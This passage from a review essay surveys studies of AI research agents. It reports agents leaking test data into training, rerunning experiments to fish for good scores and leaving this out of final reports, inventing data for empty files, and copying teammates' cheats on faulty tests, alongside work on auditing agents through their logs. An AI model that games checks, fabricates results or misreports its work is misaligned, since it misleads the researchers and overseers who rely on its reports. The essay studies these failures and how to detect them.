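The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst-trained attempt when the scores agreed, but picked it 49% of the time when that attempt had the best test score. Agent Laboratory was less affected, though it too often abandoned the best-trained attempt. This is the strongest result in the study. The problem lies in how the systems work internally, and developers can fix it simply by keeping test scores out of the selection step.

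The experiment does not measure how much a typical paper exaggerates. Real test scores seldom contradict the validation scores so completely, and a good scientist would suspect a bug if an attempt did badly in training and brilliantly on the test. The 200 choices in each column come from only 20 projects, so the results are less certain than the study's tiny p-values suggest, but the change in v2 is far too large to be due to chance.

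Two newer papers give better estimates of how much choosing entries by their test scores raises results. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), agents produced several independent entries for each machine-learning task. The entries they selected on validation data averaged a percentile score of 64.2, while picking the entry with the best test score would have given 71.0. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of tasks from data-science competitions, in which choosing the final entry by its test score raised the share that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain is real, because choosing by test score also favors entries that are truly better. But an honest researcher could not obtain it, because the test answers would not be available when choosing.

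### Claims that go beyond the results

The experiments found clear post-hoc selection in both systems, a preference for easy benchmarks in one, and arbitrary choices of measure. They found no training on test data. Several descriptions of the study make the results sound much worse.

In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025), one of the study's three authors, said that AI scientists look at the test data during training. The written summary also says that the systems "peek at test data during training", but the paper explicitly reports the opposite. The talk may have used "leakage" loosely to include the home-made datasets, which the paper discusses under the same heading. The summary also says that the systems choose easier benchmarks, though only v2 did.

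The paper describes its results inconsistently. Its abstract fairly reports "several failures, across a spectrum of severity", but its conclusion claims empirical evidence of all four errors. The abstract that Luo and colleagues submitted to NeurIPS lists the four errors and then says that their tests reveal "such vulnerabilities", without specifying which ones they found, so someone who read only that abstract would naturally assume all four.

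Critics have repeated the stronger version. Channing and Ghosh cite the study for errors that include data leakage. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) appears to cite it for the claim that AI scientists invent data when their code crashes and then report the results as if nothing had happened. The systems did invent data, but in the logs that Luo and colleagues quote, the stated reason was speed, not a crash.

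The study tested two systems for only four errors, and only on machine-learning problems. It warns against extending the results to other systems or fields. The models it used are also now well out of date. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for v2 because Anthropic had retired the model that the system normally used.

### The same errors in human research

Human researchers made all of these errors before AI systems did. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, searched the literature of fields that had adopted machine learning and found that reviewers had reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. In some of these papers, leakage had led to wildly optimistic conclusions. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that continues their survey, had reached 648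 papers in 30 fields at its last update, in May 2024.

One such paper, a cancer study, passed peer review at *Nature* and appeared there in 2020. It collected more than 600 citations before anybody found the leak, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

These counts cover only papers in which somebody looked for leakage and found it, so they do not give a rate to compare with an AI's. Kapoor and Narayanan think the total is far too low. They write in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that in many fields, researchers who systematically check a sample of studies find leakage in most of them. Medicine dominates the list, probably because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully.

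Human researchers make an error similar to choosing an easy benchmark when they compare a new method with a weak baseline. A weak baseline is a method that nobody would use if they wanted the best result, such as a slow or outdated program. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Machine learning is useful here only if it reaches an accurate enough answer faster than standard numerical methods. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

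In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recalls switching from plasma physics to machine learning as a doctoral student in 2018, partly to speed up physics. He became interested in errors of method when he tried to build on results that had impressed him and the methods did much worse than their papers had claimed.

These errors therefore do not show that AI does worse science than people, since Luo and colleagues made no comparison with humans, whose own record is poor. The stronger objection is that an agent that makes the same mistakes as a careless student may write a hundred papers in the time the student takes to write one.

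Using home-made data without saying so is different, because it has no common human equivalent. Scientists sometimes invent data, but their colleagues treat it as fraud. A student who reported a perfect score on a public benchmark after testing on an easier version they had written would probably face a misconduct inquiry.

### Newer agents

Tests on newer models give conflicting results. Yang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly, so the right response was to stop and say so. Human annotators judged what each model did. The models had no failures in 21 runs that tested for using test data, none in 21 that tested for picking flattering measures, and one in 21 that tested for choosing easy benchmarks.

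Missing data gave a very different result. In one task, the data file held only a row of column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, calculated the vibration of nonexistent pumps and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. All seven models made up data in this situation, and they differed mainly in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish from the instructions cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models invented data as often as before. Luo and colleagues saw similar behavior in older systems, so the problem persists in newer models.

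Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found something similar when they reanalysed 540 judgements of papers that nine AI agents had written about open research problems. Checks almost never found test-set leakage or other open cheating. The papers mostly failed because the text did not match the work behind it.

Other tests readily found leakage. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark and forbade them to train on the test questions. An AI auditor flagged 23 cases of contamination among five of the agents and none for a sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent loaded the test questions and repeated them ten times for the model to memorise, writing in a code comment that this was "to overfit". Another copied functions from the test and changed their names.

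Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted leaks in the data and counted how often agents took advantage of them. Their simplest example has many readings from each of a group of people or devices, which they call entities. The value to predict is

y = βx + b + noise

where x is the list of measurements, β is a set of weights that applies to everybody, and b is a private offset that belongs to one entity. The offsets cannot be learned from the measurements. But because the same entities appear in the training data and in the public test data, an agent can look up an entity's earlier values and get the offset for free. This gives an excellent public score, which collapses on a hidden test with new entities.

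In a second task, the training data contained hidden near-copies of the test rows. A third task contained only random noise, on which a valid method can do no better than a coin toss. Across seven agents, two AI judges classed 57.1% of runs as exploiting a shortcut. The rate was 82.5% when entities overlapped and 16.3% on noise.

This overstates the dishonesty a little, because the basic instructions asked only for a high public score. Using past spending to predict what a shop's existing customers will spend, for example, is legitimate, and the shop should do it. The runs with instructions that warned against leakage and overlapping entities are more telling. The agents still took a shortcut 54.0% of the time, compared with 60.2% without the warning. GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse.

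The results may conflict because the tasks differed so much. Yang and colleagues gave models short assignments in which one bad practice was the main trap. In the other two studies, the agents worked to raise a score, and the bad practice was one option among many. Long projects with a score to beat are probably closer to what an AI scientist does.

The information an agent can see seems to matter more than its instructions. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, first gave an agent published scientific benchmarks as originally released. It gamed the evaluation in five of 12 tasks by reporting scores on a favourable part of the test set, using the test data to tune its method, changing the scoring script or writing the final answers into the code.

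The researchers then rebuilt the tasks. They repaired the data splits, checked that they could reproduce the published results and moved the test data out of the agent's reach. A separate agent did the final scoring, and a third audited the logs for misconduct. Four agents worked on 25 tasks in fields from astronomy to genomics, and the auditors flagged none of the runs. At least one agent beat the best published result on every benchmark. All four agents had taken the bait in at least half of their runs for Prasad and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.6 had done so in 76.1%.

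Zhong and colleagues changed several things at once, so the hidden test data may not account for all of the improvement. They also point out that many scientific repositories lack clear scoring rules or fixed splits, and that an agent improvising in one may cheat unintentionally. Still, researchers can apply the remedy today without first building a more honest model.

Hiding the test set does not stop every kind of post-hoc selection. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI asked two of the strongest models of mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train language models. When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote while working that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies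 of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. In a separate experiment, reported by R&D World, researchers graded agent-written papers on questions they had already studied, and one researcher called the results "clearly a result of post hoc choices".

The same temptation exists outside machine learning as p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the data until one gives a p-value low enough to count as a discovery. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that frontier agents refused to p-hack in one setting and did it in up to 100% of their analyses in another. It proposes a statistical correction, partly because nobody can rely on agents to avoid p-hacking.

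*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) is more reassuring. It told two coding agents to look for whichever defensible analysis best supported a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both changes could be due to chance. But the second agent also relaxed its definition of success. In five of 20 runs with this instruction, compared with one of 20 without it, the agent said it would count the hypothesis as supported if either of two results was significant, which gave it an extra chance to declare success.

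### Why critics want to see the logs

Agents that make these errors often leave a record of them. In the experiments by Prasad and colleagues, most agents that took a shortcut had named or questioned it in their logs, with Kimi K2.5 as the main exception. Fable 5's remark about fishing also came from its working notes. A reader of the finished papers would have seen little or none of this.

Luo and colleagues measured how much a project's logs and code help in detecting the four errors. For each error, they assembled 200 projects, half with the error and half without, and asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to tell them apart. The model was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The improvement was largest for leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%.

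Even with the logs and code, the auditor also flagged 30.0% of the projects that did not contain the error, and 42.0% when checking for errors in benchmark choice. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 submitted papers contain an error. The auditor catches 78.3% of real cases, so it would flag about 78 of the 100 faulty papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would contain an error. The auditor could help an editor decide which papers to check first, but rejecting papers because of its flags alone would be unfair.

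The true accuracy could be higher or lower than measured. The two systems had produced few or no examples of leakage and metric misuse, so the researchers planted them, for example by adding the test rows to the training data and changing the logs to match. An error planted neatly in the logs is probably easier to find than one that arises by itself. But the published prompt for post-hoc selection ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying mistake, which may have confused the auditor, and newer models would probably do better. Since the auditor received the logs and code together, the experiment does not show which helped more.

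Based on these results, Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code with every paper an AI scientist produces. Reviewers of human work have never been able to ask for anything comparable, because people don't record every analysis they try, but an AI scientist's logs already exist and take almost no effort to submit. The recommendation is sound even if the study's error rates are out of date.

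The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems that people can run and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the logs or random seeds (starting numbers) needed to repeat a run exactly. Only 38% describe any method of checking that a result is new.

Checking a paper against the agent's logs also means checking where each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but they came from a different run, measure or experiment than the paper stated. A program that only looks for each number somewhere in the files would accept 87–95% of these misplaced numbers. The researchers wrote a stricter program that also checks whether the surrounding text matches the source. It confirmed 85 claims, and human annotators agreed with 78 of them.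 But it could confirm only about a quarter of all claims, and annotators traced most of the others to a proper source, so a number it can't confirm is not necessarily false.

The verdict also depends on the choice of AI judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions, and it passed twice as many as the first. A conference that wanted to reject papers on such grounds would have to choose which judge to use.

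Well-organised records are easier to audit. In *DiscoveryAgent*, researchers planted errors in several systems' records and asked AI auditors to find them. The auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's structured record than with the loose files an ordinary coding agent leaves behind. In one case, the coding agent's report had dropped a warning that the same validation data had been used both to choose the model and to grade it, and all three auditors missed the deletion.

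## How agents reason and how they do on open-ended research

An agent can keep its test data out of training, report the right measure and still draw a conclusion that its own results contradict. Somebody has to follow the agent's reasoning to catch this. Other researchers focus less on the reasoning. They give an agent a whole project and judge the quality of the finished work.

### Labelling the steps

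Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas of science. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating how a solid melts or operating a real atomic force microscope. Others require the agent to investigate. In one, it must identify the metal ions in a simulated solution. It can add reagents, heat the sample or hold it in a flame, and the simulator calculates what a chemist would see. The sample eventually runs out, so the agent can't try everything.

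The best agents did the simpler routine tasks almost perfectly. Even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the tasks that involved identifying ions or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, which is what DENDRAL was built to do.

To study how the agents reasoned, the researchers took a sample of logs and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label them:

1. The model read short, overlapping stretches of a log and marked steps as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to an answer.
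2. It drew links between the steps, for example from a test to the hypothesis it examined, or from a reading to the belief it contradicted.
3. A program checked that the quotation supporting each label really appeared in the log.
4. The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. A hypothesis with no test attached, for instance, counted as an untested claim.

An agent might suspect that a solution contains silver and add chloride, which turns dissolved silver into a white solid. If no solid appears and the agent still answers "silver", its diagram would show a hypothesis, a test and contradicting evidence, but no update.

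| Pattern | Share of logs that contain it |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and carries on without using it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and never tests it | 53% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent revises a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |
| The agent forms a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |

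The 68% figure treats an agent that overlooked one reading in thirty the same as one that overlooked them all, so it is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Keeping a belief is not always a fault either, since an agent whose first guess is right has nothing to revise. Ríos-García and colleagues did not have chemists do the same tasks, so nobody knows how often a person's notes would show the same gaps.

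Agents ignored evidence most often on routine tasks (82% of logs), where they did best, and least often on the detective work (60%). Many readings in a routine procedure need no reaction, so ignoring evidence is by itself a weak predictor of failure. Ríos-García and colleagues emphasise that agents reason in the same way whatever the task, but the drop from 82% to 60% looks like some adaptation. Still, ignoring evidence in 60% of logs is a poor record for work that consists of weighing evidence, and 63% of the logs from those tasks contained an untested hypothesis.

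### The model and the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what predicts success. They gave each model a separate set of questions about each field, some testing knowledge and others reasoning, and estimated its ability with a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

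They then used these abilities to predict how well agents would do on the main tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, the type and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix the agents' reasoning.

This comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The two scaffolds were simple and much alike. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text, and in the other it sent the requests in a fixed format. Neither had a tree of attempts like Sakana's or a second agent to criticise the work. The models varied more. They were GPT-4o, released in 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released more than a year later, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. If the three had been equally strong, model choice would have explained less of the variation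 in results.

A second experiment supports the conclusion better. The researchers put the opening steps of an earlier successful run, including the real tool results, into an agent's history and let it continue from there. Few scaffolds could offer better guidance. On routine tasks, one or two of these steps raised the success rate. On the identification tasks and on planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, which left them little to do.

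All three models are now well behind the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a model under study and the labeller. On 25 logs, its labels agreed with the experts' 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. But an expert had revised the labelling instructions until the results matched the expert's own interpretation, which accounts for some of that agreement. A written chain of reasoning also may not show what produced the answer. An agent could use a reading without mentioning it, which would be labelled as ignoring it, or cite a reading that didn't affect its answer.

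Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent reasons like this, the process behind a result gives nobody a reason to believe it. This is fair, but people can have other reasons. A chemist who doubts an agent's identification can buy the compound and compare its spectrum with the original. Careless reasoning wastes some effort but does little other harm when such a check is quick. When a check takes years, scientists have to rely on the reasoning, so grading only the answer is not much help.

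### Right answers for wrong reasons

A check can also pass for the wrong reason. *Position* (Eulig, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines 28 runs of coding agents on a particle physics problem. In a simulation, either a muon or an electron passes a light detector in ice. Both particles give off light, and the agent has to find out whether the photons' arrival times can be used to tell them apart.

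Eulig already knew a good answer:

f(W) = photons that arrive within W nanoseconds of the first one / all photons detected

The muon travels in a straight line, and the light from a short stretch of its track reaches the detector in a sharp burst. The electron's light is more spread out in time. With W set to one nanosecond and the particle passing 10 metres away, f is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

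Five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 received the question with no hint about what to measure, and none found a measure that worked at all the distances. Three computed something similar to f, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span. At 10 metres this separated the particles very well, with 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents explained that electrons produce the sharper initial burst, which is backwards. Electron events contain more photons, including a few that arrive very late. These stretch the time span, so its first quarter lasts longer and includes more of the photons. At 25 metres the share was 0.51 for both particles, so it could not separate them.

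Testing these agents only at 10 metres would have shown an accurate method with a plausible explanation. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and found it in four of the 20 runs with Opus 4.6. For eight runs with two other models, the full text of *Position* reports three cases, while its abstract on the conference's website reports four. Classifying a run takes judgement, and the paper has a single author.

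In another five runs, Eulig planted a false statement in the background material, that electrons would have the higher share of early light. All five agents rejected it because their data showed the opposite. But one of them then defended a different measure with claims that contradicted its own tables. It claimed a natural spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, for example, when it had measured 6.73.

Eulig also tried a simple scaffold that required agents to plan their plots, run the simulations, improve the plots, challenge their conclusions and tie every final claim to a result. None of these five runs ended with a wrong mechanism, compared with three of the five open-ended ones. But the instructions also made the agents test at 25 metres, where the misleading measure fails, and a run that proposed no mechanism could not count as wrong. Three of the five settled for counting photons, which involves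 no timing. Four computed f, but with windows of at least five nanoseconds, far too wide to pick out the burst, and then discarded it. When Eulig gave five agents the formula and the physics behind it, all of them applied it correctly.

The paper recommends repeating the test under one neighbouring condition, such as another distance, before believing a general claim. This takes little effort and catches claims that are too general. Eulig found the remaining cases only by recomputing the right measure, which is not possible when nobody knows the right measure yet.

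### Handing over a whole project

In tests on whole research projects, agents' engineering has improved each year, but their ideas have improved much less. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave the first version of Sakana's system a project on saving energy in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One that ran was supposed to save energy, but it used more computing power and reported better accuracy instead. The system checked novelty with simple keyword searches, so it classed a long-established training technique as new. Several of the system's papers contained invented numbers, and placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here" remained in the manuscripts.

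Beel and colleagues compared the generated papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed, because a complete paper cost $6–15 and took about three and a half hours of a person's time, and they expected engineers to overcome most of the faults.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reported in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, that their agents completed every engineering step without help, apart from one bug in the scaffold. The agents fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress experts. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

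The team calls its method a shadow evaluation. It gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answer or remember it from training. The team then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. One question was how precisely people can control a chatbot's persona. The other was how to detect when the tables a model receives no longer resemble those it was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running costs, and separate computing power for experiments.

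The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa graded the first and made the remark about post hoc choices quoted in the previous section. Viet Nguyen graded the second and objected that the agent had concluded no signal could work after trying a few without success.

Both authors thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but problems began when the first tests failed. The agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and dropped it when the result was weak. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then, with 110 hours left, began trying to show that the task was impossible.

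Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and its complaints overlapped heavily with the human experts'. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little was left to criticise. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant rejection without review.

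Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, a bias they declare. The team also gave the agents some help by extending the deadline by a day and asking for a more readable draft. With grades this low, small biases would not change the verdict, though a human researcher with only six days might not have satisfied the graders either.

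### Rediscovering a method

The Epoch AI test that Owen and Bye describe used a numerical target instead of a human grade, which is always open to dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and the target was set by Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper or had internet access, and both reran training to fish for good scores.

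Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time, counting only legitimate changes, it achieved 15%. The improvement seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both agents described their mechanisms in detail as if these mattered, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that their own notes showed they had relied on.

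Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of deception and found no significant cases. Subagents misreported results five times, and the coordinating agent caught all five. The difference may come from the tasks. Epoch's agents had a score to beat and could raise it by luck. The shadow agents had to persuade a reader, which they could do honestly with a well-supported negative result.

Epoch's test covers only one invention, chosen because it had worked. Human researchers also try many training methods that fail, and most would probably not have invented this one in the same time. The agents failed to match a selected human success, which is a harder standard than the typical researcher's output. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which could account for some of its poor result.

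### A society of 936 agents

Human science depends on colleagues checking one another's work, so a fairer test might let agents do the same. In a study published in November 2026, alphaXiv (a site for discussing research papers) and many universities let 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories work alongside one another for 12 weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. People supplied machines, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed each other's work.

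Some of the results contrast with the stubbornness of agents in the earlier studies. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own work before it came out, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and agents cited negative results as often as positive ones once both earned the same credit.

The agents were best at checking when they ran code. One laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor. The editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious fault in each. One submission's code looked up the answer key, and another's replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent audited its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically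 significant.

Referees that read only the text did much worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections openly described the weakness. When a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion. The criticisms were often worth following up, but the text-only referees could not tell which ones.

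Agents were weakest at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic mistake, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Nguyen objected to the same inference. At one point agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as evidence that a system's self-improvement had collapsed.

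Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than people but far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour needs qualifying. The "raters" Torres (2026) mentions in *No. 036* were two Gemini models that read 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints with the names removed. They scored the agents 2.01 points higher on rigour and 0.39 lower on novelty, on a ten-point scale. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones.

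These raters may also be unreliable. The same study tested 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges, and all of them failed a simple check that used texts with the words scrambled. AI judges may also mistake agents' very careful tone for careful work.

The evidence on novelty is stronger, although the comparison is biased. The researchers compared 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without losing its old skills).

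| Share of papers that | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Propose a fix that beats the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour these things, while the agents' studies had not been selected this way. Including rejected human papers would have narrowed the gap but probably not closed it, because most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader's approach, which fits the narrow range of ideas that Bisht and colleagues found in their hivemind experiment.

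### Cheating that spreads

Agents that share their work can also pass on bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass only by writing code that cheated, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

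In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record. Adding a note that an audit had withdrawn the approval, with the cheat itself unchanged, cut the share of agents who copied it from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw those cheats then cheated. Catching a cheat is not enough, probably because a rejected cheat still shows other agents a method that passes the test.

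Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, with a single planted cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% where honest agents stayed silent. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules on the next problem, but in a separate experiment cheating did persist within a single conversation.

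These rates would not carry over unchanged to science. Most of the detailed experiments used a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem, and no honest solution could pass. A researcher can usually work honestly and get a worse score. But the mechanism would matter to any archive of agent-written papers, because if a paper with leaked test data gets in, later agents will find both an example to copy and a sign that the archive allows it. The withdrawal in the agents' journal followed an early warning from the editor. Warnings also worked much better in Vaid's experiments when the cheat had not yet been accepted, with 20% of warned agents cheating, compared with 82% when the cheat was already labelled as accepted work.

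### What each kind of grade measures

Workshop reviewers would have accepted a paper by Sakana's system, while the shadow agents, which had newer models and more money, got the lowest possible grades. These results are compatible because the judges measured different things.

| What gets the grade | Who judges | What a good grade shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper in peer review | Reviewers who do not know the author | The text meets the standard of that conference or workshop | Decisions are noisy, and developers can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones |
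| A paper on a known question | The people who spent months on that question | The work made progress on it | Few papers, and judges who may favour their own approach |
| A result on held-out data | A program | The method works on that measure | It suits only questions with a score, and cannot tell a new idea from a borrowed one |
| The reasoning in the logs | A person or model that reads them | The conclusion follows from the evidence | The written reasoning may not be what produced the answer |

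Kirgis and colleagues are particularly critical of peer review. Conferences struggle to find enough expert reviewers, who are not expected to check every detail and, as the NeurIPS experiment showed, often disagree. The number of submissions also matters. If each of a system's papers has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. Sakana AI disclosed that it had submitted three, which makes its result easier to interpret than if it had announced only the acceptance.

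The same work can get a good grade of one kind and a bad grade of another. Eulig's agents got a good result at 10 metres but failed on reasoning. Sol's method scored better than its baseline but contained no useful new idea. The shadow agents were mostly honest about their evidence and still wrote papers nobody wanted to publish. To deserve the name AI scientist, a system would have to do reasonably well on all four, at least in fields where each kind of grade is possible.

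### Better scaffolds and newer models

Developers can answer most of this evidence by saying the agents were badly set up or already out of date. Cong Lu, who helped create Sakana's AI Scientist, called the shadow evaluation study interesting but thought its agents had too few guardrails, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. He thought a stricter scaffold, like the AI Scientist's, would easily solve some of the problems.

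This is surely right for some of them, since a few lines of code can count pages. Kirgis and colleagues also tried to require 48 hours of exploration before any writing, but they let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents committed to a direction early. A stricter scaffold would have removed the waiver.

Other failures look harder to fix this way. The team reran the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and added a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent spent most of its $3,000 budget on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing, and the money ran out in just over two days. It improved on the earlier attempt by using a dataset with a real shift, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. The team had also asked Claude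 Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the pilot runs. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single run, which resembles the fault it was supposed to correct.

Scaffolds seem to help with rigour. The structured replication process in the society's first laboratory, Eulig's five steps, and the drop in cheating when Zhong and colleagues moved test data out of reach all suggest this. The evidence that scaffolds help with ideas is much weaker. But designs have moved well beyond the two simple loops that Ríos-García and colleagues tested. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a shared "Station" where six agents work side by side. When an agent's time runs out, a successor can inherit its name and private notes, and the departing agent can write the successor's instructions. A successor reading those notes for the first time might backtrack where the original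 agent would not.

The argument that newer models will do better has held up well for engineering, as the change between Beel and colleagues' study and the shadow evaluations shows. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better on Epoch's test than models would have a year earlier. More reasoning also helps. In pilot runs with reasoning switched off, the agents in the shadow evaluations wrote papers so poor that the team did not send them to the graders.

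Good conduct may also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may change with the setting.

Two models released while Epoch was finishing its study also fell short of the human method's published gain, even though their training data probably included the paper describing it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch gave it the paper, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

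In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tasks test general competence more than discovery, but an agent running a project alone would need that competence too.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with stronger models and more papers. The method is well suited to repeated use because researchers keep writing papers that no model has seen. Each evaluation starts from a question that a person chose, so it would not show whether an agent can find a question worth six days of work.

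## Mathematics, where results can be checked quickly

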